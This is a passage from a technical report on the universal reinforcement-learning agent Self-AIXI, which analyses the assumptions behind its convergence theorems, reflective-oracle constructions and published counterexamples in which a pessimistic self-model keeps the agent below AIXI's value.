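Merging cannot provide this, because it works only on-policy. If Self-AIXI never takes action R after a history h, two candidate policies can assign the same probabilities to every action the agent has taken but differ in what they do after h and R. The agent's actions then never change the policies' relative weights, so the self-model's forecast after R always depends on the prior. Averaging over histories doesn't help, since the agent rejects such actions at every history on its path.

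Both values in G(h) are values in ξ, the agent's own model of the environment, so the gap measures only how far the self-model falls short of the best plan according to ξ. Even an agent that knew the rules of its environment perfectly could therefore fail the condition.

In their introduction, Catt and colleagues claim that Self-AIXI's Q-values converge to AIXI's. They don't state this as a theorem, but it follows from the condition. The difference between AIXI's Q-value for an action and the Q-value under ζ is γ times the expected gap after that action, and the condition makes the largest such difference vanish once the gap on the agent's path does. The learning argument covers only the actions that the agent takes, so the claim about rejected actions comes from the condition.

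The condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. An agent might choose exactly as AIXI does while its self-model predicts foolish behaviour after a mistake the agent never makes. The agent's value would match AIXI's even though the condition would not hold.

Catt and colleagues call the condition plausible and conjecture that it holds for Self-AIXI, apart from "some exotic counter-example classes" of environments, but they do not prove it for any class. Wyeth and colleagues call it "technical and slightly unnatural" and report that nobody has shown it for any combination of policy and environment classes. Meulemans and colleagues describe proving it for particular classes as an open problem, and they find that it fails for Solomonoff mixtures, which are common in this field. Kim and Lee count it among the "unjustified assumptions" of the 2023 paper. On this evidence, Theorem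 16 is a valid conditional result, but the conjecture needed to apply it to a universal agent looks doubtful.

Planning more steps ahead can replace the off-policy condition. If the number of steps, k, grows without limit, the planners of Meulemans and colleagues provably approach the best value available under their own beliefs without that condition. Errors in the self-model are discounted by γᵏ in the estimated value of a present action. For γ = 0.9, this factor is below 0.01 once k reaches 44, but it is 0.9 for Self-AIXI, which has k = 1. Kim and Lee keep the one-step choice and remove the condition by adding random exploration.

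### From the mixture to the true environment

The expectation in Theorem 16 is over histories that Self-AIXI would produce in ξ, but the agent acts in the true environment μ. Theorem 18, which Catt and colleagues call their main theorem, extends the result to μ. It uses dominance, which ensures that an expected gap in μ is at most 1/w(μ) times the expected gap in ξ.

If w(μ) is one in a thousand, an expected gap of 0.00001 in ξ guarantees that the expected gap in μ is at most 0.01. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the one-step gap must first fall to about 0.00000055. These are worst-case figures and the actual gap may be far smaller, but they show that the theorem guarantees little about any particular time.

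Catt and colleagues state Theorem 18 for every μ in M and mention no other condition. But its proof relies on Theorem 16, so the theorem also needs the off-policy condition and a class P that contains π_S.

Convergence in expectation still allows occasional large gaps. If the expected gap at some time is 0.01, the gap can exceed 0.1 on at most a tenth of histories. Large gaps must become less likely over time, but a single agent's history could still contain infinitely many of them. Merging itself holds with probability one, but the proof establishes convergence only in expectation because the off-policy condition compares expectations. Catt and colleagues compare Self-AIXI with AIXI rather than with the best policy for μ for a different reason, which is that AIXI itself is not asymptotically optimal.

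In Corollary 19, Catt and colleagues restate Theorem 18 in terms of Legg-Hutter intelligence, which is a policy's value in ξ. The result concerns intelligence after a long history, with the weights that the agent has by then. The abstract's claim that Self-AIXI inherits maximal Legg-Hutter intelligence is easy to misread, because the theorem doesn't cover an agent at the start of its life with prior weights, whereas AIXI has the highest score from the first step.

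### Equal value in the agent's beliefs and in fact

Theorem 18 averages over true histories but compares values in ξ. It shows that Self-AIXI's expected reward under ξ is about the same as AIXI's from the same history. Theorem 21 compares the rewards that the two policies would actually get in μ.

The proof goes from AIXI's true value to its value in ξ, then to Self-AIXI's value in ξ, then to Self-AIXI's true value. Theorem 18 covers the middle step. The last step follows from ordinary merging, because Self-AIXI's policy produced the history. The first requires the mixture to predict correctly what would happen if AIXI's policy took over from Self-AIXI's history. Ordinary merging doesn't apply here, because AIXI's policy might do something that Self-AIXI has never tried. Catt and colleagues include merging under AIXI's policy as an assumption in the theorem, but they leave it out when they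 summarise their results.

Ties show why the theorem needs an assumption like this. Suppose again that the environment is either generous or barren, and that each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. When the generous environment has weight 0.0625, playing L forever and trying R, R once both have an expected total of 4. Suppose AIXI's policy breaks this tie by trying R, R, and Self-AIXI has settled on L. Their values in ξ are equal, and the tie lasts forever because L reveals nothing. If the environment is generous, AIXI's policy would earn 10, but Self-AIXI earns 4. The extra assumption rules this case out, because R, R is certain to earn 1 in the generous environment and the mixture gives that outcome a probability of only 0.0625.

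The problem can also arise without an exact tie. In general environments, the best action in ξ need not beat the others by a fixed margin, and its advantage can shrink as the history grows. If there were always such a margin, a gap smaller than the margin would force Self-AIXI to choose the same action as AIXI. The chance of a different choice within any fixed number of steps would then go to zero, and so would the difference in true value.

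Even when all its assumptions hold, Theorem 21 shows only that Self-AIXI does as well as AIXI. Both agents may still settle for L when the generous environment is the true one and has weight 0.05. The mixture predicts the results of L correctly, so the merging assumption holds, and the two agents have the same true value.

### The self-optimizing theorem

Theorem 22 is the only one of the 2023 theorems whose conclusion is that Self-AIXI becomes optimal in the true environment. It starts from the premises of AIXI's self-optimizing result: some policy π produces a history in μ, and a sequence of reference policies π₁, π₂ and so on becomes optimal on that history for every environment in M. Catt and colleagues add one more assumption for Self-AIXI, that for every time t and every history h

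V(ζ, ξ | h) ≥ V(πₜ, ξ | h) − εₜ, with εₜ going to zero

In words, the behaviour that the self-model predicts must be nearly as good in ξ as the reference policy.

Self-AIXI's shortfall in the true environment μ, multiplied by the posterior weight w(μ | h), is at most its weighted average shortfall over all environments in M. In ξ, Self-AIXI's value is at least that of ζ, which is at least that of the reference policy πₜ minus εₜ. The average is therefore at most πₜ's average shortfall plus εₜ, and both terms go to zero. Because w(μ | h) stays bounded away from zero on histories from μ, the shortfall in μ also goes to zero. For example, if the average is 0.001 and μ has weight 0.05, the shortfall in μ is at most 0.02.

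This argument uses neither Lemma 14 nor the off-policy condition, and it doesn't need π_S to belong to P. But it relies mainly on the new assumption. AIXI's value in ξ is at least that of any reference policy by definition, whereas the proof for Self-AIXI requires nearly the same property as an assumption about its self-model. The assumption covers every possible history, although the proof uses it only on histories that π produces in μ.

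Theorem 22 is also weaker than its resemblance to AIXI's result suggests. AIXI's result is valuable because AIXI can learn from a history even if a poor policy produced it. Self-AIXI, however, treats every action in its history as its own. If P contains π, the policy that produced the history, then the self-model merges with π, and the value of its predictions approaches the value of π. The assumption can then hold only if π is nearly as good as the reference policies, which are becoming optimal, so the theorem covers only histories from a policy that was already learning to act optimally.

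Self-AIXI can fail on the two-step task. Suppose it knows the rules and takes over after a very long history produced by policy A, which plays R with probability 0.1. Its self-model predicts that it will keep behaving like A, so that after opening with R it would play R again with probability 0.1. Opening with R is then worth 0.1, and the agent opens with L for 0.4. AIXI would open with R and earn 1 from the same history. The assumption of Theorem 22 fails here because A earns only 0.37 per round on average.

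The theorem statement also seems to contain a slip. Catt and colleagues state the conclusion for an arbitrary environment ν on histories from μ, but their proof establishes it only for μ itself. Their premise likewise requires the reference policies to become optimal, on histories from μ, even in environments that those histories have ruled out. Kim and Lee avoid this problem in their definition of the self-optimizing property by judging optimality in each environment on the histories that environment produces.

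If π is Self-AIXI's own policy and the premises hold for every μ in M, the theorem implies that Self-AIXI is strongly asymptotically optimal in M. A deterministic Self-AIXI cannot achieve this in the class of all computable environments, because no deterministic policy can. Smaller classes are more promising because some admit self-optimizing policies. Catt and colleagues cite ergodic Markov decision processes and a generalisation in which the next percept depends on the last k steps. They say they have not found interesting classes M and P that also meet the assumption about the self-model.

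The table lists what each result needs, including assumptions that Catt and colleagues leave out of the theorem statements.

| Result | Conclusion | Mode of convergence | Standard reached | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 16 | Self-AIXI's value in ξ approaches AIXI's value in ξ | In expectation, over Self-AIXI's histories in ξ | Matches AIXI by the agent's own beliefs | P contains π_S; sensible off-policy |
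| Theorem 18 and Corollary 19 | The same; the corollary restates it as Legg-Hutter intelligence | In expectation, over Self-AIXI's histories in μ | Matches AIXI by the agent's own beliefs | Those of Theorem 16; M contains μ |
| Theorem 21 | Self-AIXI's value in μ approaches AIXI's value in μ | In expectation, over Self-AIXI's histories in μ | Matches AIXI in the true environment | Those of Theorem 18; under AIXI's policy, ξ merges with μ on Self-AIXI's histories |
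| Theorem 22 | Self-AIXI's value in μ approaches the best possible value in μ | With probability one, on histories that π produces in μ | Optimal in the true environment | M contains μ; reference policies in P become optimal for every environment in M; ζ is nearly as good as they are in ξ |

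## Policy classes that contain the agent's own policy

Catt and colleagues assume that P contains π_S with positive prior weight, because otherwise the self-model might never learn to predict the agent. Game theorists call this kind of condition a grain of truth. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced it in 1993 for repeated games, where players learn to predict one another if each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use.

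One has to choose P before knowing π_S, the policy it must contain, because π_S depends on ζ, which depends on P.

### Adding the policy afterwards

Catt and colleagues suggest putting the mixture environment ξ into its own class M by adding it with some weight and scaling down the other weights. Averaging ξ with itself gives ξ again, so the mixture doesn't change. They say the same logic applies to the policy class P and the agent's own policy π_S. But π_S is not the average of the policies in P, so adding it changes the mixture policy ζ. The agent then maximises against a different self-model and may choose differently.

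Suppose P contains a single policy, D, which plays R with probability 0.4 at every step. In a single round of the two-step task, opening with R is then worth 0.4, the same as opening with L. The agent breaks the tie with a fair coin, and after a first R it always plays R again. Now add the agent's policy to P with weight 0.5. After a first R, the weights of D and the added policy are proportional to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the probability of a second R is (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 1) / 0.45, or about 0.73. This breaks the tie in favor of R, so the agent now opens with R every time. The added policy does so only half the time, so P still does not contain the agent's own policy.

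The trouble here comes from breaking ties with a coin. If the agent breaks ties by a fixed rule, and ζ gives every action positive probability, adding π_S does not change the agent's choices. Any action that π_S would never take leaves the added policy with no weight, so that action's Q-value stays the same. The Q-value of the action that π_S does take cannot fall, because following π_S is worth at least as much as following ζ. That action therefore remains the best one. For example, when a policy that always plays R is added to A and B with half the total weight, the first estimate of R rises from 0.735 to 0.933, and the agent still plays R.

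So a deterministic Self-AIXI can always have a grain of truth, which makes the assumption less demanding than it first appears. But a class built this way suits only one agent. Changing the prior weights or ξ may change π_S, and the new policy then has to be added too. The method also doesn't show how hard the added policy is to compute. In general, it doesn't work for an agent that sometimes explores at random, for the same reason it doesn't work for the agent with the coin.

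### Why the computable policies may not suffice

A more natural choice for P is the class of all computable policies. Even if the mixture over this class predicts very well, that doesn't show that the class contains π_S.

The mixture ζ is not computable. If it were, a program could compute ζ's prediction at each step and take the action with the lower probability under ζ. With two actions, each choice would have probability at most 1/2, so the first t choices together would have probability at most 2^−t. But this program is a computable policy, so the probability ζ gives to its first t choices must stay above some fixed positive number for every t, which contradicts the 2^−t bound.

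Self-AIXI maximises over quantities that no program can compute, and there is no general reason to expect the resulting policy to be computable. It may be computable in easy cases, where many self-models lead to the same choice.

Meulemans and colleagues describe the same problem for slightly larger classes, made up of programs whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below. Such a class can contain its own universal mixture, but not an agent that maximises over that mixture.

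The theory may not require exact membership. Catt and colleagues remark that Self-AIXI will still perform well if P contains a policy close to the optimal one in KL divergence. This measures how much worse predictions are when they come from a distribution other than the one that generated the data. They say that known bounds for Bayesian mixtures would make this precise, but leave the proof to future work.

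For the self-model to learn, P needs a policy close to π_S, but that policy need not be close to the optimal one. If the total divergence of some policy in P from π_S is finite over the agent's whole life, the merging theorem still applies, because it requires only that ζ give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under π_S. A small fixed divergence at every step adds up without limit. For example, policy B gives R a probability of 0.9, so its divergence from an agent that always plays R grows by ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105, at each action and reaches about 105 after a thousand actions. The merging theorem therefore doesn't cover this agent.

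Closeness to the optimal policy, which the remark literally requires, gives a weaker guarantee, so the remark is doubtful as stated. The self-model can give some weight to always playing R while most of the policies that open with R go on to play L. The agent then opens with L, and its actions give the self-model no reason to favour the better policy. A version that instead requires finite total divergence from π_S looks sound for the self-model's on-policy predictions.

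### Programs that can ask about themselves

Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to ensure that the policy class contains the agent's exact policy. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015. In computability theory, an oracle is a hypothetical component that answers questions a program could not answer alone. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does this program, given this history, output R with probability greater than p?", where the program may consult the same oracle. It answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

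That last provision prevents contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output R with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs L if the answer is yes and R if it is no. Always answering yes would be wrong because the program would never output R, and always answering no would be wrong because it would always output R. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs R with probability exactly 1/2, in which case a random answer is allowed.

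An oracle's answers affect what programs do, and that behavior determines which answers are correct. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is at least one set of answers that are all correct given the behavior they produce.

Some programs run forever without producing an action. The oracle assigns their missing probability to the available actions, so that every program defines a proper policy. Meulemans and colleagues object that this assignment is arbitrary and lets programs that never halt influence the mixture in ways unrelated to their simplicity, though they note that it doesn't harm convergence to accurate predictions. Their alternative oracle answers queries about the universal mixture directly and leaves the missing probability out, but it limits programs to a bounded number of queries per action. Computing exact Q-values can require infinitely many queries, so their agents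 can only approximate these values.

### A class with room for Self-AIXI

Wyeth and colleagues take P to be all policies that a program with access to one fixed reflective oracle can compute. This includes every computable policy, since a program need not use the oracle. They show that the class contains both a suitable self-model and the agent that uses it.

To compute the self-model, a program needs the action probabilities of the other policies in the class. It can find them through repeated queries, without running those policies. The first query tests whether a probability is above 1/2, and the next tests whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the result. Each query halves the range, so ten narrow it to about a thousandth. If the prior weights sum to one and a program can approximate them to any requested accuracy, the ordinary weighted average of all the policies belongs to P.

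Simplicity priors usually fail this test, because their weights sum to less than one and a program can only approximate them from below. For these priors, Wyeth and colleagues construct a program that normalises its predictions by referring to its own probabilities, as completed by the oracle. The resulting ζ may not be an exact average, but it dominates every policy in P, and the merging proof requires only this dominance.

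The agent must next compute Q(ζ, ξ | h, a) for each action. With access to the probabilities in ζ and ξ, a program can approximate this value by adding up the discounted rewards over all futures up to some horizon, weighted by probability. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the program can bound the error and make it as small as needed by extending the horizon.

Choosing the best action is harder than it sounds, because the program can never confirm a tie by approximation. If the estimates for L and R differ by less than a millionth, the true values may be equal or may differ by a billionth. A program that waits until one action is clearly better would wait forever at an exact tie. The solution is to construct another program that outputs L with probability

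½ · [1 + Q(ζ, ξ | h, L) − Q(ζ, ξ | h, R)]

and to ask the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2. With Q-values of 0.4 for L and 0.735 for R, it is 0.3325, so the answer is no and the agent plays R. At an exact tie the probability is 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, but then both actions are equally good. With more than two actions, the agent compares each with the best so far.

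This is why the theorems promise a stochastic π_S. The agent inherits any randomness the oracle uses to break ties. A fixed tie-breaking rule can't replace that randomness, because applying one would require knowing that the values are exactly equal. The tailor-made class above avoided random tie-breaking, but its added policy may be impossible for any program to carry out, even with the oracle.

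As policy D showed, breaking a tie between two actions with an arbitrary coin flip can make their values unequal. This doesn't happen in the oracle's class, because the oracle fixes the self-model, the Q-values and the tie-breaking probabilities together. Wherever the agent randomises between two actions, they have equal value under a self-model that already accounts for this randomisation.

Theorem 30 applies this construction to any environment class with a dominant mixture ξ, provided that an ordinary program can approximate ξ's percept probabilities to any requested accuracy. The class with one generous and one barren environment meets this condition, but the class of all computable environments does not, for the same reason that the mixture over all computable policies is not computable. Wyeth and colleagues call the result "somewhat less interesting" because of this restriction.

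Theorem 31 removes the restriction by letting policies and environments share one oracle. The oracle now completes both percept and action probabilities, and it keeps the two types separate. M becomes the class of all environments that a program with the oracle can implement, including every computable environment and environments in which other agents use the oracle. Each class has its own dominant mixture, and P contains a stochastic π_S for these mixtures. This is the universal Self-AIXI that the 2023 paper assumed, although its ξ covers a different class from the one in Hutter's original AIXI.

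Wyeth and colleagues concede that sharing an oracle is hard to justify between strangers in a game, but they find it sensible for a single agent modelling itself and its world. The true environment need not use the oracle, so such an agent can still learn an ordinary computable environment.

### Approximation in the limit

No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly, but some reflective oracles are limit-computable. A quantity is limit-computable if a program can produce guesses that converge to it, even if nobody can tell how close the current guess is. Limit computability is weaker than approximation to a requested accuracy, where the program can stop once its error is small enough.

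The program that approximates the oracle builds a table of answers to the first k questions, with each answer's probability rounded to a multiple of 2^−k. It checks the table by running the programs the questions are about for k steps, then extends it to question k + 1. If no extension passes the check, it goes back and revises earlier entries. For each k there are only finitely many possible tables, so the revisions at that k eventually stop, and the tables converge to a reflective oracle. The program gives no indication of when an entry is final. The number of possible tables also grows very quickly with k. Five questions about a single action allow 33⁵, or about 39 million.

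With such an oracle, Self-AIXI's action probabilities are limit-computable too. Wyeth and colleagues prove by the same method that P contains an optimal policy for ξ, which is AIXI's policy for this class, so limit-computability gives Self-AIXI no advantage over planning. The original AIXI is harder to approximate. Meulemans and colleagues note that it is not limit-computable, though a version that comes within ε of the best value is.

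The construction therefore shows that a universal Self-AIXI can have a grain of truth, but it provides neither a practical policy class nor a rate of learning. Limit-computability also adds a second process of unknown speed, besides merging. Wyeth and colleagues do not address the sensible off-policy condition, so Theorem 16 still doesn't apply to their agent. Since P contains AIXI's policy as well as π_S, the self-model gives optimal behavior positive weight from the start. But the construction does not ensure that the agent adopts AIXI's policy, and Meulemans and colleagues prove that it can fail to do so even with a grain of truth.

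## Counterexamples in which the agent settles for less

Self-AIXI can know its environment exactly and come to predict its own actions almost perfectly, yet earn less reward than AIXI forever. This happens when its self-model is wrong about what it would do after an action it never takes.

### A trap in a known environment

The two-step task, an example made up for this report, shows how this works. Suppose the agent knows the rules, and P contains only two policies, each with weight 0.5. One is policy A, which plays R with probability 0.1 at each step, and the other is Self-AIXI's own policy π_S. Every round lasts two steps and gives its reward at the second step, and γ is 0.9 per step.

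In this setting π_S opens every round with L. When the agent considers opening with R, it updates its self-model as if it had just played R. Since π_S never opens with R, this update rules out π_S and leaves A with all the weight. A would play a second R with probability 0.1, so opening with R looks worth 0.1 in this round, compared with 0.4 for L. The agent therefore plays L, and the same happens in every later round. AIXI plays R twice and earns 1 in every round.

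The example is valid only if Self-AIXI's decision rule really produces this policy when the policy is already part of the self-model. Let π_S open with L, follow L with L, and follow R with R. The rule has to select these actions after every history:

- At the start of a round, L has the higher expected reward. It also leaves the agent with a predicted future at least as good as the one after R, so the agent plays L.
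- After an opening R, the self-model contains only A. A second R earns 1 and L earns 0, with the same predicted future, so the agent plays R.
- After an opening L, the second action does not affect the round's reward. If π_S still has weight, playing R would rule it out and leave A, which earns 0.37 a round instead of 0.4, so the agent plays L. If π_S has no weight left, the two actions tie, and a fixed tie-breaking rule can choose L.

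So if the agent opened with R, it would certainly play R again and earn 1. Its self-model gives the second R a probability of only 0.1, because the first R rules out π_S, the only candidate that predicts the second R correctly.

Everything that the 2023 proofs establish about the agent's own path still holds. Each L multiplies the odds of A against π_S by 0.9, so after 50 actions the odds are about 1 to 200, and the self-model is almost certain of L. The one-step gap also vanishes, because no single change of action looks worthwhile. What fails is the sensible off-policy condition, which limits how much larger the value gap may be after the worst action than after the action the agent takes. After a long run of L, the values are:

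| Point in the round | Best possible value | Value under the self-model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.474 | 0.189 | 0.284 |
| After opening with L | 0.466 | 0.211 | 0.256 |
| After opening with R | 0.526 | 0.168 | 0.359 |

With γ = 0.9, the condition requires the gap after R to be less than 1.11 times the gap after L. The actual ratio is about 1.40, so the condition fails at the start of every round. Making the agent more patient, with γ = 0.99, lowers the ratio to 1.08 but also lowers the limit to 1.01. In this task, the ratio is above the limit for every discount factor.

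If something forced the agent to play R, R once, it would earn 1, but A would then be the only candidate left, and the agent would go back to L in the next round.

Adding a better policy to P helps only if that policy starts with enough weight. Suppose P also contains policy B, which plays R with probability 0.9 and has 5% of the weight that A and B share, and suppose the agent values one round at a time. When the agent imagines opening with R, B's share rises to 0.32 and the probability of a second R rises to 0.357. This is still below 0.4, so the agent plays L, L. Policy A gave those two actions a probability of 0.81 and B gave them 0.01, so B's share drops below a thousandth. In the next round, the agent values opening with R at only 0.105.

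AIXI also got stuck on L when it gave the generous environment too little weight, but it was uncertain about the world, and playing L left its beliefs unchanged. Here the agent knows the world, and each time it plays L, R looks worse because the agent takes its own caution as evidence that it would not follow through.

Such predictions are self-confirming, and only pessimistic ones cause lasting harm. If the self-model makes an untried action look better than it is, the agent takes the action, and its later behaviour corrects the self-model. If the action looks worse than it is, the agent avoids the action and gets no evidence about what it would have done next.

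### The environment of ups and downs

Counterexamples are easy to construct when the policy class has only two or three members, but Meulemans and colleagues proved in November 2025 that convergence to AIXI can fail even with universal classes. A universal self-model might have been expected to avoid the problem, because the class of all computable policies contains many that would play R after R. In August 2025, Wyeth and colleagues still described the 2023 results as suggesting convergence, with gaps remaining.

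Their Theorem C.24 covers agents that search a fixed number of steps, k, before relying on the self-model, as Self-AIXI does with k = 1. The agents use Solomonoff priors, which favour short programs, over all policies and environments that a program with access to an oracle can compute. For every k, there is a computable environment and a prior of this kind for which the agent doesn't converge to the policy that plans over the infinite horizon. Self-AIXI therefore doesn't always converge to AIXI.

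The environment has two actions, "up" and "down", and its observations carry no information. Let u be a reward between 0 and 1. The rewards are as follows:

- "Up" pays u as long as the agent has never played "down".
- "Down" pays 1 if the agent has also played "down" at each of the previous k steps.
- Every other action pays 0.

A single "down" therefore forfeits u permanently, and the agent must play "down" k times without reward before the larger reward begins. In the proof, u lies between γᵏ⁺¹ and γᵏ. For Self-AIXI with γ = 0.9, that means between 0.81 and 0.9, and this example uses u = 0.85.

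Playing "up" forever then has value 0.85. Playing "down" forever gives reward 0 once and 1 at every later step, for a value of 0.9, so AIXI plays "down" if it knows the environment. Suppose that Self-AIXI's self-model predicts "up" after every history. Under this model, if the agent played "down" now, it would go back to "up" and receive no reward from then on. The agent therefore estimates the value of "down" as 0 and keeps playing "up".

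A longer search doesn't help if its length is fixed, because the environment can require one more "down" than the agent can plan. An agent that searches k = 10 steps ahead can choose ten "downs", but in the environment for k = 10 the first reward comes with the eleventh, and the self-model predicts that the eleventh action will be "up". Meulemans and colleagues write that the planner does not "trust its future self" to do the right thing. This is compatible with their proof that planners approach the best value as k grows without limit, because here the environment is chosen after k is fixed.

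Meulemans and colleagues measure the loss by comparing the values that the two agents approach on their own histories, u for the limited planner and 1 for the optimal one. The 2023 theorems instead compare values on the same history. If AIXI took over after a long run of "up", it would have to go one step without reward, so its value would be 0.9. Self-AIXI's value on that history is 0.05 lower, and the proof's limits on u keep the gap below 0.09.

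For Self-AIXI, though, the lower limit on u seems to come only from the way the proof is done. The proof uses only the self-model's first prediction after "down" and allows for a reward of 1 at every step after that. But the constructed self-model keeps predicting "up", so the agent estimates the value of "down" as close to zero. With a sufficiently extreme version of the prior, the agent should therefore settle for a much smaller u. With u = 0.4, Self-AIXI would have a value of 0.4 where AIXI could get 0.9.

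### The role of the reference machine

A program's weight under a Solomonoff prior depends on its length, which depends on the programming language. The device that runs this language is called the reference machine. The theorem relies on a reference machine chosen to make the self-model's predictions about "down" pessimistic.

The self-model expects "up" along the agent's own path if the machine gives its shortest codes to several programs that all play "up" forever. With nine such codes, one of each length from one to nine bits, these programs have a combined weight of 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/512, or about 0.998.

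The prediction after "down" is the harder part. One or more "downs" rule out every program that always plays "up", just as an opening R ruled out π_S in the trap. The prediction then depends on the remaining programs, some of which would continue with "down". To outweigh these, Meulemans and colleagues pair each remaining program with a reverting version, which copies the original until k "downs" in a row have occurred and then plays "up" forever. The machine uses nine reserved codes to make the reverting version at least eight bits shorter than the original, which gives it at least 256 times the weight.

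The two versions behave identically until the k "downs" have happened, so no earlier action can change their relative weights. After that, the reverting versions have more than 99.6% of the remaining weight, and the self-model predicts "up" with at least that probability. Reserving more codes brings the probability as close to 1 as the proof needs.

The same machine makes the agent's beliefs about the environment nearly correct. Each reserved program outputs "up" when queried for an action and follows the true environment when queried for a percept. The true environment therefore starts with at least 0.998 of the weight in ξ. This environment predicts every percept with certainty, so its weight never falls, even on histories with "downs". AIXI with this prior plays "down" from the first step.

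For k = 1, the self-model is wrong in the same way as in the trap. After a first "down", a second "down" would give a reward of 1 immediately, while the expected reward after "up" is almost 0 under the self-model. Self-AIXI would therefore play "down" again, although its self-model assigns that action a probability close to 0.

A missing grain of truth does not cause the failure. Meulemans and colleagues note that the setup has a grain of truth if the oracle is reflective. Even if P contains no exact copy of π_S, the always-"up" policy has nearly all the weight and agrees with the agent on every history the agent encounters, so the self-model's predictions along the agent's path are right from the start.

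### What is left of the 2023 conjecture

Catt and colleagues conjectured that the off-policy condition holds for Self-AIXI except in exotic classes of environments. In the example with u = 0.85, the gap is about 0.05 after "up" and nearly 1 after "down", a ratio of about 20, while the condition allows 1.11. Meulemans and colleagues say they have disproved the assumption. They are right if the assumption is taken as a claim about every universal Self-AIXI. Theorem 16 still holds, because it applies only when the condition is met.

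The theorem shows that a guarantee about Self-AIXI's value can't hold for every reference machine. Researchers usually treat the choice of machine as a detail, because changing it alters program lengths by at most a constant, and the guarantees for prediction along the agent's path hold for every choice. The natural defence of the conjecture is that nobody would choose the machine in this counterexample. The environment is simple and the classes are the standard universal ones, so only the machine is unusual, and the theorem doesn't show that typical machines are bad.

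AIXI's behavior also depends on its prior. *AIXIjs* (2017) gives a theorem that for any computable policy, there is a universal mixture under which AIXI sticks to that policy as long as the policy's value under another given mixture stays above a small threshold. A mixture can have this effect by predicting that any departure from the policy ends all reward. An AIXI with such a prior is mistaken about the world but still acts optimally according to its own beliefs. In Theorem C.24, Self-AIXI acts suboptimally by its own ξ even though it is right about the world, so different beliefs about the environment can't explain the difference between the two agents.

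A more ordinary machine would probably reduce the loss without removing it. Meulemans and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but their reverting programs suggest it. On any machine, "copy this program until the first 'down', then play 'up' forever" is longer than the original program by at most a fixed number of bits. If it takes five extra bits, reverting programs keep at least 1/32 of the weight after a first "down", however long the agent has played "up". With γ = 0.9 and k = 1, the agent then values "down" at no more than 0.9 × 31/32, or about 0.872, although its true value is 0.9. If u lies between those two numbers, an agent that knows the environment and has settled into "up" will keep playing it.

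The guaranteed loss in this case is less than 0.03, so the argument doesn't rule out a weaker conjecture, which nobody has proved either, that Self-AIXI with an ordinary machine comes close to AIXI in most environments. Meulemans and colleagues also extend their counterexample to agents that use a single mixture for actions and percepts, so keeping the two mixtures separate doesn't cause the failure.

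### Learning from another policy's actions

In the examples so far, the agent lacks evidence about the rejected action because its own behaviour never supplies any. Kim and Lee (2026) prove that an agent can also fail when it has plenty of evidence, but a different policy produced it. The agent in their Theorem 4.10 predicts its future reward directly from the history and the next action, without modelling its environment or its policy. It takes the action with the highest predicted reward, except when it occasionally explores at random.

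In the theorem, a "historic policy" acts first and then the agent takes over. The theorem holds for any prediction horizon H of at least two steps and a sufficiently small tolerance ε. With H = 2 and ε = 0.1, the formulas in the proof give γ = 0.5 and an environment much like the two-step task. The actions are L and R. Starting with L earns 0.2, R followed by R earns 1, and R followed by L earns 0. The historic policy starts with each action half the time, and after starting with R it plays R again with probability 0.1.

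On this policy's data, opening with R brings an average reward of 0.1, and opening with L always brings 0.2. The merging theorem guarantees that the agent's predictor learns these averages correctly, because the class of predictors includes the true one, which needs to look back only a few steps. The agent rounds returns down to one of M levels. The two discounted averages differ by 0.025, so the proof requires more than 40 levels to keep rounding from hiding the difference.

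At every sufficiently late takeover, the agent therefore prefers to open with L. It could earn 1 in the next round by playing R, R, but the proof shows that its expected reward is at most 0.3, even allowing for lucky exploration. The next round's reward has weight 0.25 in the discounted value, so the shortfall is at least 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175, more than the tolerance of 0.1.

The historic policy plays R, R in one round out of 20, so a long history contains many rounds that paid 1. AIXI would learn the rules from the same history and immediately play R, R. This is an instance of the self-optimizing property, which Hutter introduced for such agents in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002). Kim and Lee's agent lacks the property because it learns the value of R under a policy that usually didn't follow it with a second R.

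Kim and Lee do not state the theorem for Self-AIXI, but most of the reasoning carries over, and Self-AIXI fails as it did when it took over from policy A. If M contains the true environment and P contains the historic policy, Self-AIXI's estimates approach 0.1 for R and 0.2 for L, because the historic policy opens with each action often enough to make the forecasts after that action accurate. Without exploration, Self-AIXI earns exactly 0.2 in the next round, and its shortfall is at least 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2.

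At the takeover, unlike Kim and Lee's agent, Self-AIXI has a mixture environment that already contains the information needed to find the best plan, and only its self-model is misleading. One could therefore train the mixture environment on another policy's history and leave that policy's actions out of the self-model. This wouldn't work for an agent that learns only to predict returns, because its predictions mix the effects of the environment with those of the policy. The remedy requires knowing which actions were the agent's own, and it wouldn't protect Self-AIXI from a pessimistic prior.

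The proof of Theorem 4.10 counts only the loss in the first round after the takeover, and the agent may recover as it collects data from its own behaviour. But if Self-AIXI never explores, the error can be permanent. Suppose that P contains only A and π_S, as in the trap, and that A produced the earlier history. In that history, A sometimes opened with R, which ruled out π_S. No action can rule out A, because A gives every action a positive probability. Self-AIXI then opens with L in every round and keeps predicting that it will behave like A.

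## Convergence with random exploration

A pessimistic self-model lasts only as long as the agent never tests it. Kim and Lee therefore have Self-AIXI act at random now and then. Their version still works out which action a∗ has the highest Q(ζ, ξ | h, a), but it takes that action only with probability 1 − τ. With probability τ, the exploration rate, it picks uniformly among all n available actions, a∗ included:

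π_S(a | h) = (1 − τ) · [a = a∗] + τ/n

The bracket equals 1 for the preferred action and 0 for any other, so every action has probability at least τ/n after every history. The random actions are part of the agent's policy, so the self-model has to learn how often they occur.

An earlier post, *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025), considers agents whose actions may be randomly changed between decision and execution, such as a robot cleaning up a nuclear site where radiation flips bits in its computer. If every action keeps some fixed chance of being executed, the agent's Q-values converge to the true ones. In a footnote, Wyeth admits to "smuggling in a free exploration rate". Kim and Lee make the exploration an explicit part of the agent and give a proof.

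### The trap with exploration

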